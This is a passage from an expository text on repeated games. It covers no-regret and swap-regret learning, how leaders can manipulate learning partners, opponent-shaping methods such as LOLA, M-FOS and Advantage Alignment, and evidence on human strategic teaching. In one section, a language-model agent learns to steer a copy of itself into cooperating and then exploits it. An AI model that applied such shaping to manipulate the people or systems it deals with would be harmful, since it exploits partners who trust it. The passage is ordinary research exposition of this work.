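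*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) later combined parts of both approaches in a program that prepares up to five leading strategies, each with its own target, and a following strategy that accepts each of those targets. In each round the program picks one strategy, increasingly favouring those that have earned high payoffs. The leading strategies still punish a partner that departs from the target until it has lost more than it gained by departing. The program plays only one role at a time, but it can return to teaching after it has followed, and it can accept a target that its partner prefers. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) tested a program of this kind, S++, in chicken. S++ learned to give way to Bully and to bully a simpler learner.

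## The case for following: what learning guarantees and where it fails

Most of the leading strategies described so far need to know the partner's payoffs, and the programs that test their partners also need a good guess about which partners they might meet. A follower needs neither. If its regret per round shrinks to zero, in the long run it earns about as much as the best single action would have earned against its partner's actual moves, even if the partner is trying to make it fail.

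### What a follower can guarantee

Exponential weights, a standard no-regret rule, keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(1 + ε)^(total ÷ h)

Here h is the highest possible payoff, and the learning rate ε sets how strongly the rule favours actions with high totals. Suppose a leader always cooperates in the assurance game. After 100 rounds, the totals are 300 for cooperating and 200 for defecting. With ε = 0.1 and h = 3, the weight on cooperating is about 24 times the weight on defecting, so the learner cooperates with probability 0.96.

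*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with a suitable ε, the expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k ÷ n), where k is the number of actions and n the number of rounds. In the assurance game, this bound is 0.05 after 10,000 rounds. The rule has to randomise because a partner that could predict every move could make every move fail, which is how the planner described earlier beat fictitious play at matching pennies.

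Vanishing regret also keeps a player safe. Some single action earns at least the security level against whatever mix of moves the partner makes over the whole game, so the learner earns at least about that much in the long run. TPCM(A) needs a separate monitoring stage to achieve this.

Followers can also get high payoffs from being led, as Q0 did when Bully guided it to the better equilibrium in the assurance game. But this depends on the leader's preferred outcome happening to suit the follower, which it didn't in the game of chicken.

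### Why regret misses an offer to cooperate

The guarantee is much less useful when the leader makes its cooperation conditional, as tit-for-tat does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates gives up 2 points if its partner cooperates in that round and 1 if its partner defects. Its regret for not always defecting is therefore at least the number of rounds in which it cooperated. For regret per round to vanish, the learner must cooperate in close to none of the rounds, whatever its partner does, so no leader can teach it to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, it ends up with about 1 point per round when it could have earned 3 by cooperating.

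Hartline describes the standard model behind these rules as stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. The definition of regret makes the same assumption, so against tit-for-tat it overstates what constant defection would have earned.

By this measure, Q1 did badly when it learned to cooperate with Godfather and earned 2.95 per round. Godfather cooperated in 95% of rounds, and always defecting against those same moves would have earned 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.80. Q1's regret was therefore 1.85 per round, even though no other learner in those experiments did as well in the prisoner's dilemma.

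A regulator who wants sellers to compete might prefer pricing algorithms that don't respond to offers to cooperate. But for a player with a single long-term partner, the stateless model omits what makes cooperation worthwhile.

### What a leader can take from a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a leader can always get close to its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. The leader plays its best mixed strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best one for the learner.

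The earlier game with Up and Down shows why this works. If the leader plays Up with probability 0.35, the learner earns 0.70 on average from Right and 0.65 from Left, so each time it plays Left it adds 0.05 to its expected regret. If its regret per round goes to zero, the share of rounds in which it plays Left must also go to zero, and the leader's average payoff approaches 3.65. This may take a long time. If the learner uses exponential weights, Hartline's bound allows it to play Left in up to two-thirds of the rounds in a 10,000-round game, and in up to 7% of the rounds in a million-round game.

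The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is dominated, where an action is dominated if some alternative is always at least as good. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, but in that game the learner defects and the leader gets a payoff of 1.

The leader can get more than its Stackelberg value against some common learning rules, which Deng and colleagues call mean-based. These rules, which include exponential weights, nearly always play an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. The table gives a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the leader's payoff first.

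| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants the combination of Bottom and Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid. The most it can earn from any fixed mixture is 0. Suppose that it instead plays Top for 1,000 rounds and then Bottom for 1,000, and that the learner always picks the action with the highest total:

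| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Leader's payoff per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,000 | Top | Left | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,100 | Bottom | Left | 0 |
| 1,101 to 2,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 |

By round 1,000, Left has a total of 100, Right has 0 and Mid has −1,000. The leader's switch to Bottom erases Left's advantage in 100 rounds, but Mid needs 1,000 rounds to recover. In the meantime the learner plays Right, and the leader averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. Hartline describes an earlier result in which a seller can take the entire gain from trade of a buyer who learns in this way.

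### Swap regret

The learner in this example has no regret in the usual sense. It earned a total of 0, and no single action played in all 2,000 rounds would have earned more. But if it had played Mid in the 900 rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 900 in those rounds.

Swap regret counts such missed opportunities. It compares what the player earned with what it would have earned by replacing each of its actions, wherever it occurred, with a chosen substitute:

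swap regret = max over π of Σₖ [R(π(aₖ), bₖ) − R(aₖ, bₖ)]

Here π is a rule that assigns a substitute to every action, such as "play Mid whenever you played Right, and otherwise change nothing". The learner's swap regret is 900, or 0.45 per round.

A learning rule with vanishing swap regret in effect keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played each action. When the learner starts playing Right, its record for Right is nearly empty, so a few more rounds are enough to show that Mid would do better. The learner then switches to Mid, the leader loses 2 per round, and the leader's plan fails.

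Deng and colleagues prove that no leader strategy can beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting margin against a learner with vanishing swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Because swap regret vanishes, the learner's action in each group is nearly a best response to the mixture of moves the leader played there. The leader therefore earns no more in that group than it could by committing to the same mixture, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The leader's average over all groups can't exceed that value either.

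When a player has only two actions, vanishing regret implies vanishing swap regret. The player can replace both actions with the first, replace both with the second, or exchange them, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains. Learners with vanishing regret are therefore protected in assurance and chicken.

According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), a leader's best long-run reply to a learner with no swap regret is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round. The learner can still end up with a poor outcome, such as giving way forever in chicken. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learning rule doesn't have low swap regret, there is some game in which a leader can get more than its Stackelberg value.

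The protection can take a long time to work. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader gains 1 whenever the learner makes a mistake that lowers the learner's own payoff by only 0.01. A learner whose swap regret is still 0.005 per round could be making that mistake half the time, which would give the leader 0.5 per round instead of 0.

Learners are also harder to protect from manipulation when a leader faces several of them. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of an online marketplace whose owner deals with many sellers. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time. They design algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers use them, but the sellers must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that no fast method exists in general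 unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute.

### Why a player would rather teach

Even when a player can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against a learner, it often has a reason to lead instead of learning too. Schipper (2021) proves this in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* for uncoupled learning rules, which use a player's own payoffs and everyone's past moves but not the partner's payoffs.

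Suppose that when both players use such a learning rule, they reach a Nash equilibrium in every game that has a pure-strategy equilibrium. Schipper's theorem states that either player could then do better by teaching instead. Averaged over these games, a teacher can earn at least the Stackelberg value of committing to a single action, which is strictly more than it would earn by using the rule.

Schipper's example is based on two competing firms that choose how much to produce. The teacher's payoff comes first.

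| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher plays Top | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Teacher plays Bottom | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Top always gives the teacher more than Bottom, and the learner's best response to Top is Right, so the only equilibrium gives each player 13. In a second game, Bottom gives the teacher 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9. Bottom is then always better for the teacher, and the only equilibrium is Bottom and Left.

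The learner can't tell these games apart, because only the teacher's payoffs differ. If the teacher plays the first game exactly as the rule would play the second, the learner will settle on Left. The teacher then gets 15 instead of 13, and the learner gets 7 instead of 13.

The teacher doesn't need to know the learner's payoffs in advance. If the learner remembers only a fixed number of rounds and always reacts the same way to the same recent history, a teacher with a longer memory can observe the learner's responses and then exploit them.

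Schipper finds that the incentive to teach disappears if players only ever face two kinds of game, neither of which includes chicken. In the first kind, each player can find its equilibrium action just by discarding dominated actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, a single outcome is best for both players, as in the assurance game.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) considers two players who both have no swap regret. Either could secure its Stackelberg value by switching to leading, so neither would gain by switching only if both already earn about that much. In chicken they can't both earn that much, for the same reason that two safe programs can't be best responses to each other there, so at least one player would gain by leading.

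### The best program to commit to

A leader can influence a partner that plans ahead in more ways than it can influence a no-regret learner. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina et al., 2024) studies a leader that announces its full strategy for a game of known length T. The partner then chooses its best reply.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader could announce that it will cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game. The partner's best reply is to cooperate in every round except the last. Over 100 rounds, the leader gets 3 × 99 = 297 and the partner gets 302.

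A harsher program earns the leader more. It defects for the first 50 rounds and cooperates for the last 50, but switches to permanent defection if the partner ever defects. The partner still does best by cooperating until the final round, which gives the leader 5 × 50 + 3 × 49 = 397 and the partner 152, more than the 100 the partner would get if both always defected.

To find out how far a leader can go, Collina and colleagues choose the share αᵢⱼ of rounds in which the leader plays i and the partner plays j:

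maximise Σ αᵢⱼ M₁(i, j) subject to Σ αᵢⱼ M₂(i, j) ≥ the partner's security level

In the prisoner's dilemma, the solution is for the partner to cooperate in every round while the leader cooperates in one-third of rounds and defects in the rest. The leader would average 4.33 and the partner 1. The leader's payoff under extortion also approaches 4.33 as the extortion factor grows.

The program then turns these shares into a fixed sequence, ordered from the partner's lowest payoff to its highest. If the highest payoffs came first, the partner could collect them and then stop cooperating. For an 11-round game, the sequence has six rounds in which only the partner cooperates, three of mutual cooperation and two in which only the leader cooperates. The leader averages 3.55 per round and the partner 1.73. In longer games, the rounds in which only the leader cooperates make up a smaller share of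 the total, so the leader's average gets closer to 4.33.

Computing a good program is fast for two players, but even approximating one is NP-hard for three. Collina and colleagues show that the partner's best reply can also be NP-hard to find, even if the leader announces a simple program, although replying to the programs they propose is easy.

A no-regret learner would respond to these programs by defecting, and the threat would leave both players with about 1 per round. No-regret rules can also do poorly as leaders. Collina and colleagues give a game in which the leader's dominant action earns it 0.25 once the partner responds, while repeating an inferior action earns it 0.5. Repeating the inferior action has a regret of 0.25 per round, because the dominant action would have earned 0.75 against the same moves. They prove that no rule in this game can have vanishing regret and also do nearly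 as well as the best leader.

### Choosing a learning rule for a strategic partner

A player often has to choose its learning rule without knowing its partner's payoffs. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) assume that the player commits to a rule and the partner plays its best response. One rule dominates another if it earns the player at least as much whatever the partner's payoffs are, and clearly more for some of them. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

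Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare learning rules by their menus. A rule's menu is the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that a partner could bring about against it, and the partner picks whatever it likes best. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, which lies inside the menu of every other no-regret rule. They prove that no-swap-regret rules are Pareto-optimal, but that other rules dominate exponential weights and its relatives in large classes of games.

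No-swap-regret rules are Pareto-optimal, but so are infinitely many others, and the best choice depends on which partners are likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat earns 3 against a partner that plans ahead, while constant defection earns 1. Against a partner that always cooperates, tit-for-tat still earns 3, but constant defection earns 5.

A learner can even benefit from being open to manipulation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite research on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner uses a manipulable rule. They suggest a designer could start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes likely to help the learner.

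In simulations, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026, *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*) found that a learning rule with a stronger guarantee can earn lower payoffs in a game of ordinary length. They paired exponential weights with a no-swap-regret rule for 1,000 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, every pairing of these rules settled on mutual defection within about 100 rounds.

In battle of the sexes, where each player prefers a different equilibrium, exponential weights averaged 0.70 and the no-swap-regret rule 0.36. Both rules have the same long-run protection in this game because it has only two actions. The difference arose because the no-swap-regret rule learns more slowly, since it divides its experience among separate copies of exponential weights, one for each action. The faster learner settled on its preferred action first and the slower one adapted to it, so a follower can end up leading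 just by learning faster than its partner. When Xu and colleagues raised the slower rule's learning rate to compensate, the averages were 0.53 and 0.55.

### How Q-learners compare with people

Q-learners that remember past rounds can discover that cooperation brings later rewards, so they don't face the same obstacle as no-regret learners. Even so, they cooperated less than people did in *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The comparison covered 12 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, with three payoffs for mutual cooperation and four discount factors between 0.5 and 0.95. For the people, the discount factor was the chance that the game would continue after each round.

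People cooperated more than Q-learners with the standard settings in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When the discount factor and the reward for cooperation were both low, these Q-learners never cooperated, while people sometimes did. Q-learners that explored more cooperated more than people when the discount factor and the reward were both very high, but still cooperated less when both were low or intermediate.

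People and algorithms also sustained cooperation differently. Both used tit-for-tat, but people often used grim trigger, which stops cooperating after a defection, while the algorithms often used win-stay, lose-shift. Some algorithms learned a strategy that cooperates only after both players defect. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. When Kasberger and colleagues regularly changed the algorithms' partners within larger groups, this strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common.

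People played only with people and algorithms only with algorithms, so the lower cooperation rate applies to pairs of Q-learners and doesn't show how a Q-learner would respond to a person who tried to teach it.

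## Training an agent to lead: opponent shaping

A designer worked out in advance how Bully and Godfather should lead. An agent can also learn to lead if its training accounts for how its play changes what its partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the partner is an ally. The designer supplies the agent's payoffs, and the agent searches for the behaviour that earns it the most while its partner adapts. That behaviour may be generous or exploitative.

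### Looking one update ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA. In their simplest experiments, a player's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent's policy is θ₁, the partner's is θ₂, and V₁ and V₂ are their long-run payoffs under those two policies.

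An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, treats its partner's policy as fixed and takes a small step in the direction that most improves its own payoff. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take such a step, and maximises the payoff it will get afterwards:

change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ and η are the agent's and the partner's step sizes. The first term is the naive learner's update. The second term multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy by how much the agent's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. It therefore favours changes to the agent's policy that lead the partner to learn something useful to the agent.

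Suppose that both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma start out cooperating half the time, whatever happens. To keep the example small, the agent adjusts only its chances of cooperating after the partner cooperates and after the partner defects, while the partner adjusts a single overall chance of cooperating. With η = 0.1, the pressures on the agent's two probabilities (before multiplying by δ) are:

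| | After partner cooperates | After partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive term | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Shaping term | +1.05 | −1.40 |
| Total | +0.30 | −2.15 |

The naive term lowers the agent's probability of cooperating, whether the partner has just cooperated or defected, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round. The shaping term raises that probability after the partner cooperates and lowers it after the partner defects, because the partner has more reason to cooperate if the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection. The agent therefore moves towards tit-for-tat. If the agent couldn't react to the partner's moves, the shaping term would also push it towards defection, since a partner gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

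Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and usually learned tit-for-tat. When only one player used LOLA, that player averaged −1.28 and its naive partner −1.54, so both still did better than two naive learners.

This version of LOLA requires the partner's policy, payoffs and learning rule. It can estimate the policy from the partner's moves, but this works less reliably. In the Coin game, players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's policies, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate them.

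LOLA also looks only one update ahead and assumes that its partner is naive, which is wrong when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

### Treating the partner's learning as a game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, extended the planning horizon by turning the partner's whole course of learning into a larger game, the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a complete episode of the original game:

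1. The agent, M-FOS, looks at the two policies from the last episode and chooses its next policy.
2. The players play an episode with their current policies, and M-FOS receives its total payoff from that episode as its reward for the step.
3. The partner updates its policy by its own learning rule, and the next step begins.

M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over 100 such steps. It may accept a low reward in one episode if this teaches the partner something that leads to higher rewards later. It doesn't need the formula for the partner's learning rule, because it can observe the results of that learning. In larger games, where it can't see the partner's policy, it uses a record of recent play instead.

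Lu and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma as Foerster and colleagues, with these average payoffs:

| Players | First player | Second player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive with naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA with naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA with LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS with naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS with LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS with M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner earned less against M-FOS than it would have by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. The learner adjusted back and forth, but its steps were too small to reach its best response in time. Against a partner that found its best response before every episode, M-FOS settled on a strategy close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson and averaged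 −0.71.

Later methods made this approach more practical. M-FOS uses separate networks to play the game and to shape the partner. SHAPER, the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), does both with one network that keeps its memory between episodes.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, corrected the way such agents assign credit to their moves. Learners usually play a batch of B games in parallel and update their policy from all of them together. A move in one game therefore changes the partner's later behaviour in every game. The method, COALA-PG, gives each move the credit

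(1/B) · (reward in the rest of this episode, in this game) + (1/B) · (reward in all later episodes, summed over all B games)

Suppose an agent plays 100 games, and defecting in one gains it 2 points now but makes the partner slightly less cooperative, so the agent later loses 0.05 points in each game. An agent that considers only the game in which it defected counts a net gain of 1.95 points. COALA-PG averages the effect over all 100 games, which gives 2/100 − 5/100 = −0.03, so the agent learns not to defect. Meulemans and colleagues show that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode, which can obscure the signal it needs to learn shaping. COALA-PG also works without access to the partner's policy or learning rule.

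### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in an ordinary learning rule. Many reinforcement learning methods, including PPO, make a move more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it led to a higher payoff than the player could otherwise expect in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A¹ in round t with

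A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ over earlier rounds k) · A²ₜ

The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, with recent rounds counting most. A² is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The agent becomes more likely to choose moves that help the partner when the sum is positive and moves that hurt the partner when it is negative.

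For example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent would lose 1 by making a move and its partner would gain 2. If the previous round brought the agent 2 more than expected, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 2.24, so the agent learns to make the move. If the previous round brought 2 less than expected, the modified advantage is −4.24, and the agent learns to avoid the move.

The formula assumes that the partner is more likely to choose actions it values highly and will keep learning to raise its payoff. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, LOLA's update has a similar form. They also prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but the term also can't move two players out of mutual defection once they have fully settled there.

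In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested them in a negotiation game where two players bid for items they value differently. Ordinary PPO agents bid high for everything and did badly against each other. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by a player that always bid high.

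Advantage Alignment needs information about the partner's rewards during training because it has to estimate the partner's advantages. Its results may also be hard to reproduce. Before a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether existing methods matched their published results, and excluded Advantage Alignment because it did not.

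### An application to investment policy

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years of climate risk. Five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate change, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The spending lowers the risk of heatwaves, heavy rain and drought for every company, but each company pays for its own contribution.

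With the original settings, the simulation did not behave like a social dilemma. PPO agents ended with about the same total wealth whether or not the investors had a strong incentive to favour green companies. Duque and colleagues prove, using a simplified model, that the dilemma exists only when climate spending is moderately effective. If it is too ineffective, it isn't worthwhile even for the group, and if it is effective enough, each company will pay for it out of self-interest. In the full simulation, they made climate spending 70 times as effective to create a dilemma.

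In this version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, even when the PPO investors had green incentives. Its agents spent much less on the climate, but they spent when the risk was rising and still reached the lowest climate risk possible in the simulation. PPO agents trained to maximise everyone's total reward found the best outcome only when there were no more than two companies and two investors, whereas Advantage Alignment still found it with ten agents.

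This is weak evidence that one leader could guide a real market, because all the companies and investors learned by Advantage Alignment. The companies also shared one set of parameters, as did the investors. Duque and colleagues found that sharing parameters helped Advantage Alignment but hurt PPO, so they compared Advantage Alignment with sharing to PPO without it.

Their explanation for the success also suggests that shaping may not be the whole cause. Early in training, an agent's estimates of what it can earn lag behind its improving play, so most rounds seem to go better than expected. This makes the record of past advantages positive, and the agent starts treating other players' gains partly as its own. The bias steers agents away from selfish outcomes early on, but it fades as the estimates improve and would not exist if they were perfect.

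### Shaping among language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape another. Both players used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose its move with a single token, such as "C" or "D". Any other token was penalized with a score one point below the game's lowest payoff.

In the baseline, two naive learners each saw a description of the game and the outcome of the previous round. After every episode of 20 rounds, both used PPO to update a small set of added parameters. Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one of them with a shaper, trained by a method they call ShapeLLM. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". It kept this count for five episodes and updated only after the fifth, while its partner updated after each one. The shaper was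 therefore learning to maximise its payoff over a period in which its partner changed.

The first three games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and matching pennies. The other two were the stag hunt, or assurance game, and a prisoner's dilemma that gave only the shaper a higher payoff for mutual cooperation. These two tested whether shaping could benefit both players. The table gives one player's payoffs, with hunting stag and swerving counted as cooperation.

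| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Modified dilemma (shaper) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | −5 | 1 | 1 |

In matching pennies, the winner got 1 and the loser −1. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. These are the average payoffs per round:

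| | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's training went through three phases. Both players cooperated often at first, and then the shaper cut its cooperation sharply. Next it held its cooperation steady, which kept the partner cooperating. Finally, it slowly reduced its cooperation until it was defecting almost all the time while the partner still cooperated.

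The shaper did better than any leader could against a partner that best-responds. Such a partner would get at least 1 per round, which would limit the shaper to about 3.67. The actual partner got only 0.10, though it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting, so it had not learned its best response. By then it may have defected too rarely to discover that defection gave a higher payoff. The shaper also exploited partners that started out less cooperative, but it had to cooperate with them for longer first.

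The extra information alone did not produce these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count for the current episode, the pair still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the better-informed learner at first seemed to benefit, averaging 2.60 to its partner's 1.38. But when different action labels made the partner more likely to go straight at the start, the better-informed learner gave way every time. Against the same kind of partner, the shaper still got its best outcome.

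In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on the poor equilibrium, whereas every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. The shaper had a selfish reason for this, since mutual cooperation is its best outcome. In the modified dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to create that reason by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The partner also learned to cooperate, although its payoffs did not change. The researchers also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but it would then have had a reason to cooperate even with a partner that always defected.

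These were short games with two moves and no conversation, and both players were copies of one small model. Larger models that can make promises or threats in words might be better at shaping, or harder to shape.

### What decides between cooperation and exploitation

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a shaper does best by exploiting a naive partner. Cooperation there depends on the partner being able to shape too.

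*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) builds on Meulemans and colleagues' explanation of how shapers come to cooperate with each other. An agent that trains with naive learners first learns to extort them, which requires getting them to cooperate. When two such agents meet, each tries to make the other more cooperative, and both partly succeed. Training should include both naive learners and other shapers, because the naive learners give agents an initial reason to move away from constant defection.

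Weis and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce the same effect. Their agents played half of their games with each other and half with randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of partner they had. To do well, an agent had to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. The agents learned to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. If they knew who their partner was, or trained only with each other, they ended up defecting against each other.

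Weis and colleagues then examined the steps separately. They trained an agent to adapt to fixed strategies, stopped its training, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. When two of these extortioners trained together, both became more cooperative. They cooperated partly because each was open to exploitation, which allowed the other to influence it.

Lee and colleagues combined both kinds of behaviour in one agent, DUOS. Its learning rule is itself trained. After each match, a network uses the agent's experience to update its policy. During the first stage of training, DUOS played copies of itself in 40% of cases, naive learners in another 40%, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected in the remaining 20%.

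After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner playing against DUOS was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When two copies of DUOS played each other, they were cooperating in 99.8% of rounds by the end. To check that DUOS was shaping the naive learner, Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS had changed its policy during the matches.

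Two shapers do not always end up cooperating. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, each player loses 100 in a crash, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each kept driving straight to make the other swerve. The outcome can also depend on the training method. As the earlier table shows, M-FOS exploited LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful policies. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, the two cooperated and earned about −1 each.

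A designer who wants a cooperative leader therefore can't rely on shaping alone, and has to choose the agent's payoffs and training partners carefully. M-FOS, for example, learned to cooperate with itself by training first with naive learners, which were gradually replaced by other M-FOS agents. But an agent that has learned to cooperate with other shapers may still exploit a naive partner, as DUOS does.

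It is also uncertain how well shaping works outside small games. In the Coin game, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning and did not shape its partner. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets the partner's beliefs instead of directly targeting its policy. This can improve behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games, but in richer games with hidden roles the results are sensitive to how accurately the agent estimates payoffs and how strongly it weights the shaping term.

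## Do people teach each other, and can they teach machines?

According to Schipper's theorem, players have a reason to teach, but people may not notice it or may think that teaching requires giving up too much. Economists call it strategic teaching when a player accepts a lower payoff now to change what a partner expects and does later. Many people do this in experiments, mostly when they keep the same partner and have enough to gain. They also do it with machines, and in one market game they seemed to do it more with machines than with each other.

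### A model with learners and teachers

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, describe a population with two kinds of player. Adaptive players learn only from the past. They keep a score for every action, and after each round they credit the action they played with the payoff it earned. They also credit the other actions with a fraction δ of what those would have earned:

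credit for action a = R(a, b) if the player chose a, and δ · R(a, b) if it did not

Here b is the partner's move and R is the player's payoff. Old credits fade with time, and players choose actions with higher scores more often. Suppose δ is 0.5 and a player in the assurance game defects while its partner cooperates. Defection gets a credit of 2, and cooperation gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If δ were 0, the player would learn only from payoffs it received, as Q0 does, while at 1 it would learn equally from payoffs it missed, as a fictitious player does. The rule is called experience-weighted attraction, or EWA.

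Sophisticated players know that others learn this way, and they use the learning rule to predict what those others will do. The farsighted ones compare whole plans of play, predict how the adaptive players would react to each, and choose the plan with the highest total payoff, even if it begins with a loss. Sophisticated players also have a belief, which may be wrong, about how many others are sophisticated.

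Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to guessing games and to repeated trust games. In a trust game, a borrower meets a series of lenders who can see how the borrower treated earlier lenders. The borrower can teach later lenders to lend by repaying the first few. The model described and predicted people's choices better than EWA alone, and predicted them better than a standard reputation model in which players sometimes make mistakes.

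The teaching model's advantage over reputation models seems small, however. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tested a version on 25,000 observations from 28 experimental sessions, and it fitted only modestly better than a reputation model. In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho later allowed for both long-lived players who teach and long-lived players who think only about the current round.

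### How to recognise a teacher

A good fit is indirect evidence of teaching. Experimenters can get more direct evidence by asking players what they expect their partner to do, then checking whether the players knowingly gave up money.

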